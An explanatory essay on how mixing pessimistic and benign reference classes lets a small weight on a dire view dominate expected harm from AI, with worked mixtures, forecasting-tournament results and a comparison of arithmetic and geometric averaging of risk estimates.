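# Tail dominance of pessimistic reference classes in expected harm from AI

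## Reference classes, priors and mixtures

Published estimates of the chance that advanced AI will end in disaster for humanity run from almost zero to near certainty. Someone who has read the arguments at both ends may reasonably be unsure which to believe. One way to handle this uncertainty is to give each view a probability of being right and average the estimates using those probabilities as weights. Nearly all of the expected harm in the average can then come from the most pessimistic view, even if that view is given only a few percent chance of being right. This effect is called tail dominance, and people disagree about whether it is a good reason to worry about AI or a sign that something is wrong with the averaging.

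### Two classes for one case

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar to the case in question, so that the frequency of an outcome among them can serve as a starting estimate. For example, a motor insurer cannot observe one driver's accident risk, but it can count accidents among drivers in the same city, and it can narrow the set by age or type of car. This frequency supplies a prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing the specific evidence about it. The insurer then adjusts the estimate using the driver's own record. The example of estimating a driver's risk from similar drivers comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that argues existential risk from AI has no reference class.

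Every case belongs to many sets at once. A driver may be a Londoner, a 22-year-old and the owner of a sports car, and the accident rates in those sets differ. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. It is fairly mild for drivers, because an insurer has thousands of past claims and can check which groupings predict well. There is no such record for AI that outperforms people across the board, and two of the sets that people use for it give nearly opposite answers.

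One reference class is inventions that a sensible observer at the time might have feared would cause human extinction, and none of them has. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, an essay that tallies events such as wars, famines and epidemics, uses a much lower threshold, the death of 1% of the world's population within a decade, and still finds no technology that was itself the cause.

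Humanity has survived every threatening invention so far, but the next one could still be fatal. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's collection of reference classes for this question, estimates that chance by starting from a standard prior for an unknown rate, Beta(½, ½), and updating it on the number of threatening inventions survived. After *n* of them, the estimate is 1/(2 + 2*n*), which is 1 in 22 (about 4.5%) for ten inventions and 1 in 202 (about 0.5%) for a hundred. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many past inventions count as threatening, which is a subjective judgment, and when the list is short it depends more on the prior than on history. Freitas-Groff suggests reading such figures as something like an upper bound.

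The rival reference class is the arrival of a more capable species. Between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of mammal species died out, compared with the roughly 4% expected from the background rate. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* attributes most of the excess to humans, with climate change contributing. Losses were worst among large animals and lightest in Africa, where other mammals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences. If advanced AI would be to humans what humans were to the mammals that died out, the starting estimate of harm should be high.

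A weakness of this class is that nearly all of its evidence comes from one species, humans. Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has caused an extinction, so some versions of the estimate spread the extinctions caused by humans over all eight living great ape species, which divides the estimate by eight. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* also leaves open whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction, so it is unclear whether the human case is typical.

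### Why trading classes settles little

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, compares two reference classes for AI that give opposite answers. About a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. On about a dozen occasions in the human lineage, a more intelligent species arose from an older one, and the older one disappeared each time, so the base rate is about 100%. People who argue about AI risk online call this exchange "reference class tennis". It can go on indefinitely because neither class provides a reason to prefer it over the other. That reason has to come from a claim about what AI is like, such as whether it is a tool that its makers control or an agent that competes with them, and the two sides already disagreed about that.

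Exchanging arguments can do little to bring forecasts of AI risk together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment from spring 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics read, forecast and argue with one another for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

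Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. It seems to come partly from their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The institute chose its participants because they disagreed, so the study does not show how opinion divides in general. It is still decent evidence that careful people can hold on to different reference classes after a long and informed argument.

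Freitas-Groff does not think the tennis objection is fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of frequencies still indicates a reasonable range, and listing the classes at least shows which one a high or low estimate depends on. These points seem right, but they don't include a rule for choosing among the classes.

### Mixing instead of choosing

A mixture is a prior that combines several rival views, called components, and weights each by the probability that it is right. A simple mixture has two components, a benign one based on past inventions and a pessimistic one based on the fate of other species. If the pessimistic component has weight *w*, the benign one has weight 1 − *w*. Being certain that AI is just another invention means setting *w* to 0, and being certain that it is a new species means setting *w* to 1.

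A mixture appeals to people who do not know which class applies, because they believe neither of those things. The essay replying to Cowen makes a related point with the example of an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. No base rate exists for such an event, yet nobody would conclude that the chance of harm is zero. An estimate has to represent this uncertainty as a number, which in a mixture is *w*.

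Mixing reference classes replaces the question of which class to use with the question of how much weight to give each, which may be no easier to answer. A mixture can also have more than two components. Freitas-Groff also looks at governments and corporations as a sort of collective superintelligence, defects in consumer products, accidents with existing AI systems, and known extinction threats such as asteroids. A mixture can include as many of these as anyone finds credible, provided that the weights add up to 1.

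### A coin of unknown bias

In a mixture, we are uncertain both about which component is right and about what will happen if it is. *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* uses the example of a friend's coin that may be fair or may favour either side. The friend flips three heads in a row, and the problem is to estimate the chance of a fourth.

Suppose that before the first flip, the coin's bias *x*, the share of heads it would give in the long run, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A coin with bias *x* gives three heads in a row with probability *x*³, so after three heads the probability density of each bias is proportional to *x*³. Biases near 1 are now more likely than before, and biases near 0 are very unlikely. The probability of heads on the next flip is the average of *x* over this new distribution, which is the integral of *x*⁴ from 0 to 1 divided by the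 integral of *x*³, or (1/5)/(1/4) = 80%.

A laboratory has flipped a second coin a million times and found that it lands heads 80% of the time. For a bet on one flip, the two coins are equivalent. But if the next flip comes up tails, the estimate for the friend's coin falls from 80% to 67%, while the estimate for the laboratory's coin hardly changes. The 80% figure is enough for placing the bet, but it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is about the coin and how much is about the flip.

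For AI, the unknown bias corresponds to which component is right, and the flip corresponds to whether catastrophe then follows. The analogy is imperfect because no one can observe the AI equivalent of three flips first. Also, "every bias is equally likely" is a tolerable starting assumption for a coin, but it is far from obvious what the equivalent would be for rival theories of machine intelligence.

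### From weights to expected harm

The essay goes on to give a worked mixture for a fictional character, Harriet, who is torn between three views of AI:

| View | Harriet's weight | Chance of catastrophe if the view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has no useful ceiling and a runaway system is inevitable | 5% | almost 100% |
| Progress is slow enough for warnings and safeguards, though things could still go wrong | 70% | 1% |
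| Current AI is hype, and the real thing is a century off | 25% | one in a trillion |

Each figure in the last column is a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if that component is right. Multiplying each conditional risk by its weight and adding the products gives the mixture mean, which is the overall probability of catastrophe. For Harriet that is 5% + 0.7% + practically nothing, or 5.7%. Keeping the table as well as the total makes the estimate easier to update. If Harriet reads that laboratories are worse at guarding dangerous technology than she had supposed, she can raise the risk within the middle view and leave the other two nearly unchanged.

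The two milder views can be folded into one benign component with a weight of 95% and a conditional risk of about 0.74%, which is the average of their risks in proportion to their weights. In symbols, let *q* be the conditional risk under the pessimistic component and *b* the conditional risk under the benign one. The mixture mean *m* is then

*m* = *w* × *q* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its harm. If catastrophe does harm *H* and the other outcomes do none, the expected harm is *m* × *H*, where *m* is the overall probability of catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is *q* in the pessimistic reference class, which has weight *w*, and *b* in the benign class, which has weight 1 − *w*. The pessimistic class therefore contributes *w* × *q* × *H* to the expected harm, and the benign class contributes (1 − *w*) × *b* × *H*.

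Tail dominance is the claim that the pessimistic part of the mixture mean is much larger than the other part, even though *w* is small. Harriet is 95% confident that the pessimistic view is wrong, yet it supplies 5 of her 5.7 percentage points. Those who accept the reasoning conclude that a person can be largely sceptical about AI risk and still have cause to take it very seriously. Some sceptics agree, and one participant in the institute's study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The reasoning can be challenged in three ways. First, the pessimistic component may not deserve its few per cent, which may simply be the number people give to anything they cannot rule out. Second, acting on it may be fanatical, where fanaticism is the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough harm can outweigh any sure good. Third, it may be wrong to base a decision on the mixture mean when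 the person deciding gives the pessimistic component so little weight.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The formula works only if *q* and *b* are probabilities of the same event, but people who write about catastrophe from AI often mean different events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and disempowerment, in which people permanently lose any real influence over the long-term future, possibly while living in comfort. These outcomes overlap, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Gorillas, for example, are not extinct, but humans control their future. For the same reason, Freitas-Groff, who measures extinction and loss of resources separately, gets far higher figures for loss of resources.

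Surveys and forecasts count different outcomes as catastrophes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) takes its question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who in March 2026 put extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. Only the survey question covers a world where people are healthy but permanently ruled by machines. Many experts also give no time frame, as Grey and Segerie point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

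The choice of outcome and time period can greatly change how far apart forecasts are. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, its sceptical and worried groups ended more than a hundredfold apart. When it asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. A mixture that took its benign figure from one question and its pessimistic figure from the other would not give the probability of either outcome.

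## How a small weight comes to supply most of the expected harm

Suppose someone wants a single probability that AI will cause a permanent catastrophe this century. The chance is 50% on the pessimistic view and 0.1% on the benign view, which is close to the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. This person finds the pessimistic view hard to believe and gives it a weight of 5%. These numbers are only illustrative.

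In symbols, *w* = 5%, *q* = 50% and *b* = 0.1%. The pessimistic component adds 5% × 50%, or 2.5 percentage points, to the mixture mean, and the benign component adds 95% × 0.1%, or 0.095 points. The mean is therefore about 2.6%, and about 96% of it comes from a view that the person thinks has a 5% chance of being right. If a catastrophe would do the same harm *H* on either view, the pessimistic view also supplies about 96% of the expected harm, because *H* multiplies both contributions equally.

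### The share and the threshold

Let *s* stand for the pessimistic share, which is the pessimistic contribution divided by the mean:

*s* = *w* × *q* / (*w* × *q* + (1 − *w*) × *b*)

It is easier to see what drives the share by dividing one contribution by the other, which gives odds:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*w* / (1 − *w*)] × [*q* / *b*]

The first bracket is the odds that the person gives the pessimistic view, here 1 to 19. The second is the ratio of the two conditional risks, here 500 to 1. Their product is about 26, so the pessimistic component adds about 26 times as much to the mean as the benign one, which again makes it 96% of the total. The pessimistic view supplies most of the mean because its risk estimate is 500 times higher, while its weight is only 19 times smaller.

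This calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, with the catastrophe as the evidence. The pessimistic view's share of the expected harm is the probability that the view was right, given that a catastrophe has happened. Someone who learned only that a catastrophe had happened should put the odds at 26 to 1 that the view was right. But no catastrophe has happened, so the person's confidence in the view stays at 5%, and its 96% share of the expected harm is no reason to think it probably true.

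The pessimistic component supplies more than half of the mean when the product of the two brackets is greater than 1, which happens when

*w* / (1 − *w*) > *b* / *q*

In the example, *b*/*q* is 0.002, so the threshold is a weight of just under 0.2%. Someone who is 99.8% confident in the benign view still gets about half of the expected harm from the other view. If the other view's weight is below the threshold, most of the expected harm comes from the benign view.

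| Weight on the pessimistic view | Pessimistic contribution (points) | Benign contribution (points) | Mixture mean | Pessimistic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.60% | 83% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.095 | 2.6% | 96% |
| 20% | 10 | 0.08 | 10.1% | 99% |

Above the threshold, the share rises quickly and then levels off, because it cannot pass 100%. As the weight increases from 1% to 20%, the share rises from 83% to 99%, while the mean grows about seventeenfold. A large share is therefore a poor guide to how worried the person ought to be, and the mean is a better one.

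The mean also can't be higher than *w* + *b*, which is 5.1% in the example, because no conditional risk can be higher than 100%. Someone who gives the pessimistic view a weight of 5% therefore cannot end up with a 20% chance of catastrophe, however high the risk is under that view. Tail dominance raises this person's estimate from a tenth of a per cent to a few per cent. That is a large change for anyone deciding what to do about AI, but the estimate is still well below a pessimist's.

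### What moves the mean

Cutting the benign risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, lowers the mean only from 2.6% to 2.5%. Cutting it to zero barely lowers the mean further, because the pessimistic component still adds 2.5 percentage points. Halving either the pessimistic weight, to 2.5%, or the pessimistic risk, to 25%, lowers the mean to about 1.35%.

The pessimistic share measures how sensitive the mean is to *q*. When the share is 96%, a 10% fall in *q* lowers the mean by 9.6%, while a 10% fall in *b* lowers it by about 0.4%. Where the pessimistic share is large, the mean is roughly *w* × *q*. This approximation omits only the benign contribution, so its error is never more than *b*. The mean therefore changes roughly in proportion to *w*, and doubling *w* from 5% to 10% raises the mean from 2.6% to 5.1%.

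A sceptic about AI risk who shows that ordinary technologies are even safer than most people suppose lowers *b*, but this barely changes the total expected harm. To lower the total much, the sceptic has to argue that AI is less likely to be the kind of thing pessimists describe, or that humanity would have a good chance even if it were. Similarly, a pessimist who collects accidents with existing software raises *b*, which makes little difference unless the accidents are also a reason to raise *w*.

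Only the product of *w* and *q* affects the total. A weight of 5% on a risk of 50% adds 2.5 percentage points, as does 10% on 25%, or 2.5% on certain catastrophe. People can therefore report the same probability of catastrophe while disagreeing about both *w* and *q*. A safety method that halved *q* would halve the 2.5 points in all three cases, but someone who thinks catastrophe is certain on the pessimistic view would be the least likely to believe that the method works.

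### Doubt about a safety argument

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same two-term sum to scientific reports about catastrophic risks, with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its test case. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and arguments that look sound sometimes contain a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. If the chance of such a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

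Ord and colleagues accept that, in arbitrary cases, doubt about an argument could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But they point out that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it, so nearly any alternative figure raises the total. For the same reason, the correction matters only when the starting figure is very low. An error term that raises 0.001% to 0.002% would raise 10% only to 10.001%.

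Unlike the second component of the AI mixture, theirs represents only the possibility that the argument has a flaw, and they give it a low conditional risk. Suppose a person sees a 5% chance that the case for the benign view of AI is flawed, and thinks the risk would still be only 0.1% if it were. The mean then stays at 0.1%, because the risk is the same in both components. So finding a hole in the argument for safety does not by itself justify a *q* of 50%. A *q* that high requires a positive argument that advanced AI would be dangerous, and *w* has to be the probability that this argument is right, which may be a good deal lower than the probability that the argument for safety is wrong.

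Ord and colleagues also point to a remedy in a second argument for safety that does not depend on the first, since the chance that both are flawed is smaller than the chance that the first one is. For AI, this would lower *w*, the number that matters, whereas making the first argument more precise would lower only *b*.

### The same weight with other risks

titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, invents Harriet, who cannot decide between three views of AI. Her pessimistic view supplies 88% of her total risk of 5.7%. That share is lower than the 96% in the running example, even though her pessimistic view is twice as grim, because her two milder views together carry a risk of 0.74% instead of 0.1%.

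Harriet's total depends little on how she divides her weight between the second view, on which progress is slow enough for safeguards to work, and the third, on which current AI is hype, even though these are very different pictures of the technology. If she moved all 25% of her weight on the hype view to the second view, her total would rise only from 5.7% to about 5.95%. Moving a single percentage point from the second view to the first would raise it by about one point, four times as much.

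Dominance depends on the pair of conditional risks as well as on the weight. Here is a weight of 5% applied to five different pairs:

| Where the two risks come from | Pessimistic risk | Benign risk | Mixture mean | Pessimistic share | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 96% | 0.2% |
| The institute's two groups, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 90% | 0.6% |
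| Harriet's three views | about 100% | 0.74% | 5.7% | 88% | 0.7% |
| Running example, with the benign risk estimated from ten past inventions | 50% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 37% | 8.3% |
| The institute's two groups, wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 30.5% | 7% | 43% |

The second row uses the median forecasts of real people, and the pessimistic view still supplies nine-tenths of the total at a weight of 5%. The mean is lower than in the running example because the worried group's forecast is 20% rather than 50%, but the gap between the groups is wide enough to keep the pessimistic view's share high.

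In the fourth row, the pessimistic view no longer supplies most of the expected harm. If Freitas-Groff's list of survived inventions has a hundred entries instead of ten, the benign risk drops to 0.5%, the mean falls to 3.0% and the pessimistic share rises to 84%. In this range, the length of the list decides which view supplies most of the expected harm. The claim that *b* hardly matters is therefore true only when *b* is small compared with *w* × *q*. Someone who starts from a short list of close calls gets a fairly high risk from the benign view, and so has reason to worry about AI even without the pessimistic one.

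The last row fails for a different reason. The two groups nearly agreed on the wider question, and any mixture of their answers lies between 30% and 40%, so the choice of weights matters little. Tail dominance occurs only when estimates of a risk's size differ extremely.

### Very pessimistic people

For someone who is nearly certain of disaster, a similar calculation applies to the chance of survival. Take a person who gives 95% weight to a view on which catastrophe is 99% likely, and 5% to the benign view with its 0.1% risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95% × 1% plus 5% × 99.9%, which is about 5.9%. The benign view supplies 84% of that, so most of this person's hope lies in the pessimistic view being wrong. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about the argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one.

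A small weight on the benign view supplies most of the chance of avoiding catastrophe only if the pessimistic view leaves almost no chance of avoiding it. If the pessimistic view puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, as in the running example, even a person who gives that view 95% weight has about a 52% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the benign view supplies only a tenth of that.

### Many views at once

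With more than two views, each one adds its own weight times its own conditional risk:

*m* = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the risk on the first view, *p*₂ the risk on the second, and so on. A view dominates if the product of its weight and its risk is larger than the sum of the other views' products. The dominant view may be neither the most probable nor the one with the highest risk.

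The cosmologist in the title of titotal's essay is an extreme case. A journalist asks him for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will switch it off. He says he has no idea but, when pressed, gives a 1% weight to each of a hundred ranges, the lowest running from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ and the highest from 10% to 100%. His median estimate is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the mean is 0.43%, or 1 in 230, and the journalist prints that as his prediction.

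If the weight within each range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the top range adds about 0.39 points to the mean, 90% of the total. Each lower range adds a tenth as much as the one above it, so those below the top three or four add almost nothing. They still lower the mean, though, because they take weight away from the top. One commenter on the essay works out that the mean depends only on where the lowest range begins. If the cosmologist had stopped at 10⁻¹⁰, he would have had ten ranges with 10% each, and the mean would have been 4.3%. If he had gone down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would have been 0.04%. He has no particular reason to prefer any of these starting points, yet the choice changes his answer a hundredfold. As in the simpler cases, the mean is roughly the weight on the dangerous possibility times its risk, but here the cosmologist has set that weight by accident.

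Real opinions about AI are less extreme, but they vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers from the 2023 survey. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. If each respondent is one component with equal weight, the half who answered 5% or less supply at most 2.5 of the 16.2 points, so at least 84% of the mean comes from the other half. The highest 5% of answers, at 70% or more, supply at least 3.5 points, more than a fifth of the mean. This dominance is milder than in the running example because the total comes from a large part of the profession. It also depends on using the mean, since the median is unaffected by how high the highest answers are.

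The 241 language models in the same study disagreed much less, probably in part because they had learned from the same published estimates. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. If two views held those two estimates, the higher one would need a weight of about 18% to supply half of the total.

### When the harms differ in size

The calculation so far assumes that every catastrophe does the same harm, *H*. If the harms differ, *H* no longer cancels, and the threshold changes in proportion to their ratio. Suppose the catastrophe on the benign view is a collapse that humanity recovers from, a tenth as bad as the permanent collapse on the pessimistic view. The threshold weight then falls from 0.2% to 0.02%.

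Counting ordinary harms can reduce the pessimistic view's share of the expected harm. Suppose that the benign view, on which AI is a normal technology, also includes a 50% chance of a lasting but limited harm, such as widespread unemployment, and that this would be a hundredth as bad as the permanent catastrophe. With a weight of 5% on the pessimistic view, its share of the expected harm falls from 96% to 81%. If the limited harm would be a tenth as bad, the share falls to 34%, and most of the expected harm comes from the benign view. Whether the pessimistic view dominates can therefore depend on how bad someone thinks a serious but limited harm is compared with a permanent catastrophe.

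Insurers routinely deal with this kind of problem. Fung (2021), in *Maximum weighted likelihood estimator for robust heavy-tail modelling of finite mixture models*, notes that a few large losses usually make up the largest part of what an insurer pays out. He models claims as a mixture, with several components for small and moderate claims and one for very large ones, and argues that fitting the large claims well matters more than fitting the small ones closely. Insurers can check the result against past claims, which no one can do for a permanent catastrophe.

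A view may also assign probabilities to a range of possible harms instead of predicting a single size. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls so slowly that they can govern the average. Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023), in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*, give a new proof of a known theorem that if a mixture of finitely many distributions has at least one fat-tailed component, its tail thins out at the same rate as that of the fattest-tailed component, however small that component's weight. Suppose the chance of a harm greater than *x* is e^(−*x*) under the benign view and 1/*x*² under the pessimistic view, which has a weight of 1%. The pessimistic view then supplies about 6% of the chance of a harm greater than 5, 69% of the chance of one greater than 10, and practically all of the chance of one greater than 20. With a smaller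 weight, it still comes to dominate, but only at larger harms. Haxholli and Lorenzi warn that in a small sample, ordinary outcomes from the thin-tailed component can hide the fat tail, so a reassuring record does not rule one out. The theorem also assumes that the weight is fixed and the tail has no upper limit. Panov and Morozova (2021), in *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity*, show that the thin-tailed component can govern the extremes if the weight shrinks quickly enough as observations accumulate, or if the fat tail stops at a low enough maximum, such as an upper limit on the harm that AI could do.

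## Arithmetic mean, median or geometric mean

The mixture mean is an arithmetic mean, and tail dominance depends on that choice. The median or geometric mean of the same views is far smaller, and the pessimistic view hardly affects it.

### Three averages of the same two views

In the running example, a person gives 5% weight to a view that puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and 95% to a view that puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 2.6%. The weighted median, the risk with half of the weight on either side of it, is 0.1% because 95% of the weight is there. It would stay at 0.1% until the weight on the pessimistic view passed 50%, and then jump to 50%.

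The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 50% has odds of 1 and a risk of 0.1% has odds of 1/999. To average them, raise each view's odds to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

pooled odds = [*q* / (1 − *q*)]^*w* × [*b* / (1 − *b*)]^(1 − *w*)

In the example, the weighted geometric mean of the odds is 1^0.05 × (1/999)^0.95, or about 1/707. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.14%. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the weighted mean of the log odds, so some people call this method averaging log odds.

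| | Arithmetic mean | Weighted median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Benign risk falls to 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.01% | 0.016% |
| Pessimistic risk rises to 99% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.18% |
| Pessimistic weight rises to 20% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 0.40% |
| Pessimistic weight rises to 60% | 30% | 50% | 5.9% |

Switching to the geometric mean reverses an earlier result. Showing that ordinary technology is ten times safer than people think barely changes the arithmetic mean but lowers the geometric mean by a factor of about nine. Doubling the pessimistic risk raises the arithmetic mean substantially but barely changes the geometric mean. The geometric mean would reach 2.6% only if the pessimistic view had a weight of about 47.5%.

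Low estimates can dominate the geometric mean, as high ones can dominate the arithmetic mean. Harriet, titotal's undecided character, gives 25% weight to the view that current AI is hype and the risk is one in a trillion. Her arithmetic mean is 5.7%. If her "almost 100%" for the worst view means 99%, her geometric mean is about 0.005%. Moving the 25% from the hype view to the view that puts the risk at 1% would raise the geometric mean to 1.6%, about 300 times as much, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on how close to zero the lowest estimate is, and people are no better at judging one in a trillion than they are at judging 50%.

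### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which a health economist posted in 2022 under the name Froolow, shows how much the choice of average can matter. The essay was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, which offered prizes for arguments good enough to change its estimates. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) had been invented. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

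Froolow used a model from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. Froolow asked people interested in AI risk for the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened. Of the 42 who answered, 14 called themselves experts to some degree.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
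| Systems that share their makers' goals are much harder to build than attractive ones that do not | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately sets the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The product of the six averages is 18.7%. Froolow objected that multiplying averages discards the disagreement among respondents. A simulation instead picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each product represents one way the world might be. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher.

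The lopsided shape is real, and it comes from multiplication. Six answers of 60% give a risk of 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, a sixth of what it was. If one rises to 100%, the product only reaches 7.8%. A high answer to one question can't make up for a very low answer to another, so many worlds end up with low risk.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes mostly from using the geometric mean. Resampling spreads the risk out without lowering its arithmetic mean, because when the picks are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the averages, which on these answers is again 18.7%. The published arithmetic figures are somewhat lower (Froolow put the simple average at perhaps 15%, and a commenter gave 9.65%), which suggests that the versions of the simulation used different inputs. Both are still at least six times the headline 1.6%.

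Froolow acknowledged the method's weaknesses, the most serious of which is that it fails when answers to different steps are correlated. Suppose half of a group answers 90% at every step and the other half answers 30%. Their own overall risks are 53% and 0.07%, with an arithmetic mean of 27%. Shuffling their answers gives an average of 60% a step and an overall mean of 4.7%. The distortion looks smaller in the real survey, at least in the arithmetic mean. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their average was 23.2%, not far above the method's 18.7%. The experts among them gave a higher direct average of 39.1%. But all the respondents had chosen to answer a survey about AI risk, so no way of averaging their answers can measure the risk itself.

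### Two coins and a bet

One commenter on the essay objected to the average, not the survey. Suppose a fair coin determines which of two biased coins is flipped next, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip comes up heads is 50%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is about 10% for heads and also about 10% for tails, so the two probabilities add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

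This example counts only against the geometric mean of probabilities, and Froolow had used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of 99 and 1/99 multiply to 1, so their geometric mean gives the right answer of 50%. The commenter accepted this and changed the example so that the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and pressing a button pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so pressing the button is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which implies an average loss of about $11. Someone who ignored the geometric mean and pressed many such buttons, with the chance redrawn each time, would make money on average.

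The same arithmetic applies to an insurer that covers 10,000 boilers. Suppose 5% of them have a hidden flaw that gives a 50% chance of an explosion, while the rest have a 0.1% chance. The insurer should expect 250 explosions from the flawed boilers and about 10 from the sound ones, so about 2.6% of all the boilers would explode. Premiums based on the geometric mean of the probabilities, 0.14%, would cover 14 explosions.

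Froolow had an answer to this in the essay, which takes its method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found alien civilisations when estimates suggest there should be many. If God flips a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion, yet an empty sky is no surprise, so the mean count is misleading. But the probability of an empty sky is 50%, which is itself the arithmetic mean of 0% on heads and 100% on tails. We should therefore average the probability of the event in question rather than a related quantity, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is already such a probability.

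The geometric mean also depends on how someone describes the uncertainty. In a game with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball, the organiser might choose at random between an urn with 19% dangerous balls and one with 1%, or among ten urns, one with 99.1% dangerous balls and nine with 0.1%. The player's chance is 10% in both versions, which differ only in how much of the chance lies in the choice of urn and how much in the draw. Yet the geometric mean of odds is 4.6% for the two urns and 0.3% for the ten, and the weighted median for the ten is 0.1%.

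In the exchange that followed, Froolow expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and cared more that people should look at the whole distribution and, above all, find out which kind of world they are in. Froolow also identified their point of disagreement, which was whether the 5,000 products are more like forecasts to combine into a good one or more like possible outcomes to bet on. The commenter proposed treating the two stages differently, by pooling the forecasters' answers to each question geometrically, working out the resulting distribution of overall risk, and then taking the arithmetic mean of that distribution before making any decision.

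### What the geometric mean does well

In a test that pooled 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median, and a version that moved the pooled forecast further from 50% did better still. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122, with recent forecasts given more weight in all three. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The weighting mattered more than the choice of average, since removing it raised the geometric mean's score by 0.014, more than twice the gap between the geometric and arithmetic means.

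This result is hard to apply to catastrophe. When estimates lie between 10% and 90%, the two means usually differ by three percentage points or less, and questions that resolve within a few years mostly concern ordinary events. The Brier score also penalizes errors in small probabilities very little. For events that happen 2.6% of the time, forecasting 0.14% understates the risk eighteenfold but adds only about 0.0006 to the score, a tenth of the gap between the two means' scores on Metaculus. A logarithmic score penalizes that mistake more, and the geometric mean did better on that score too, but again on questions very different from catastrophe.

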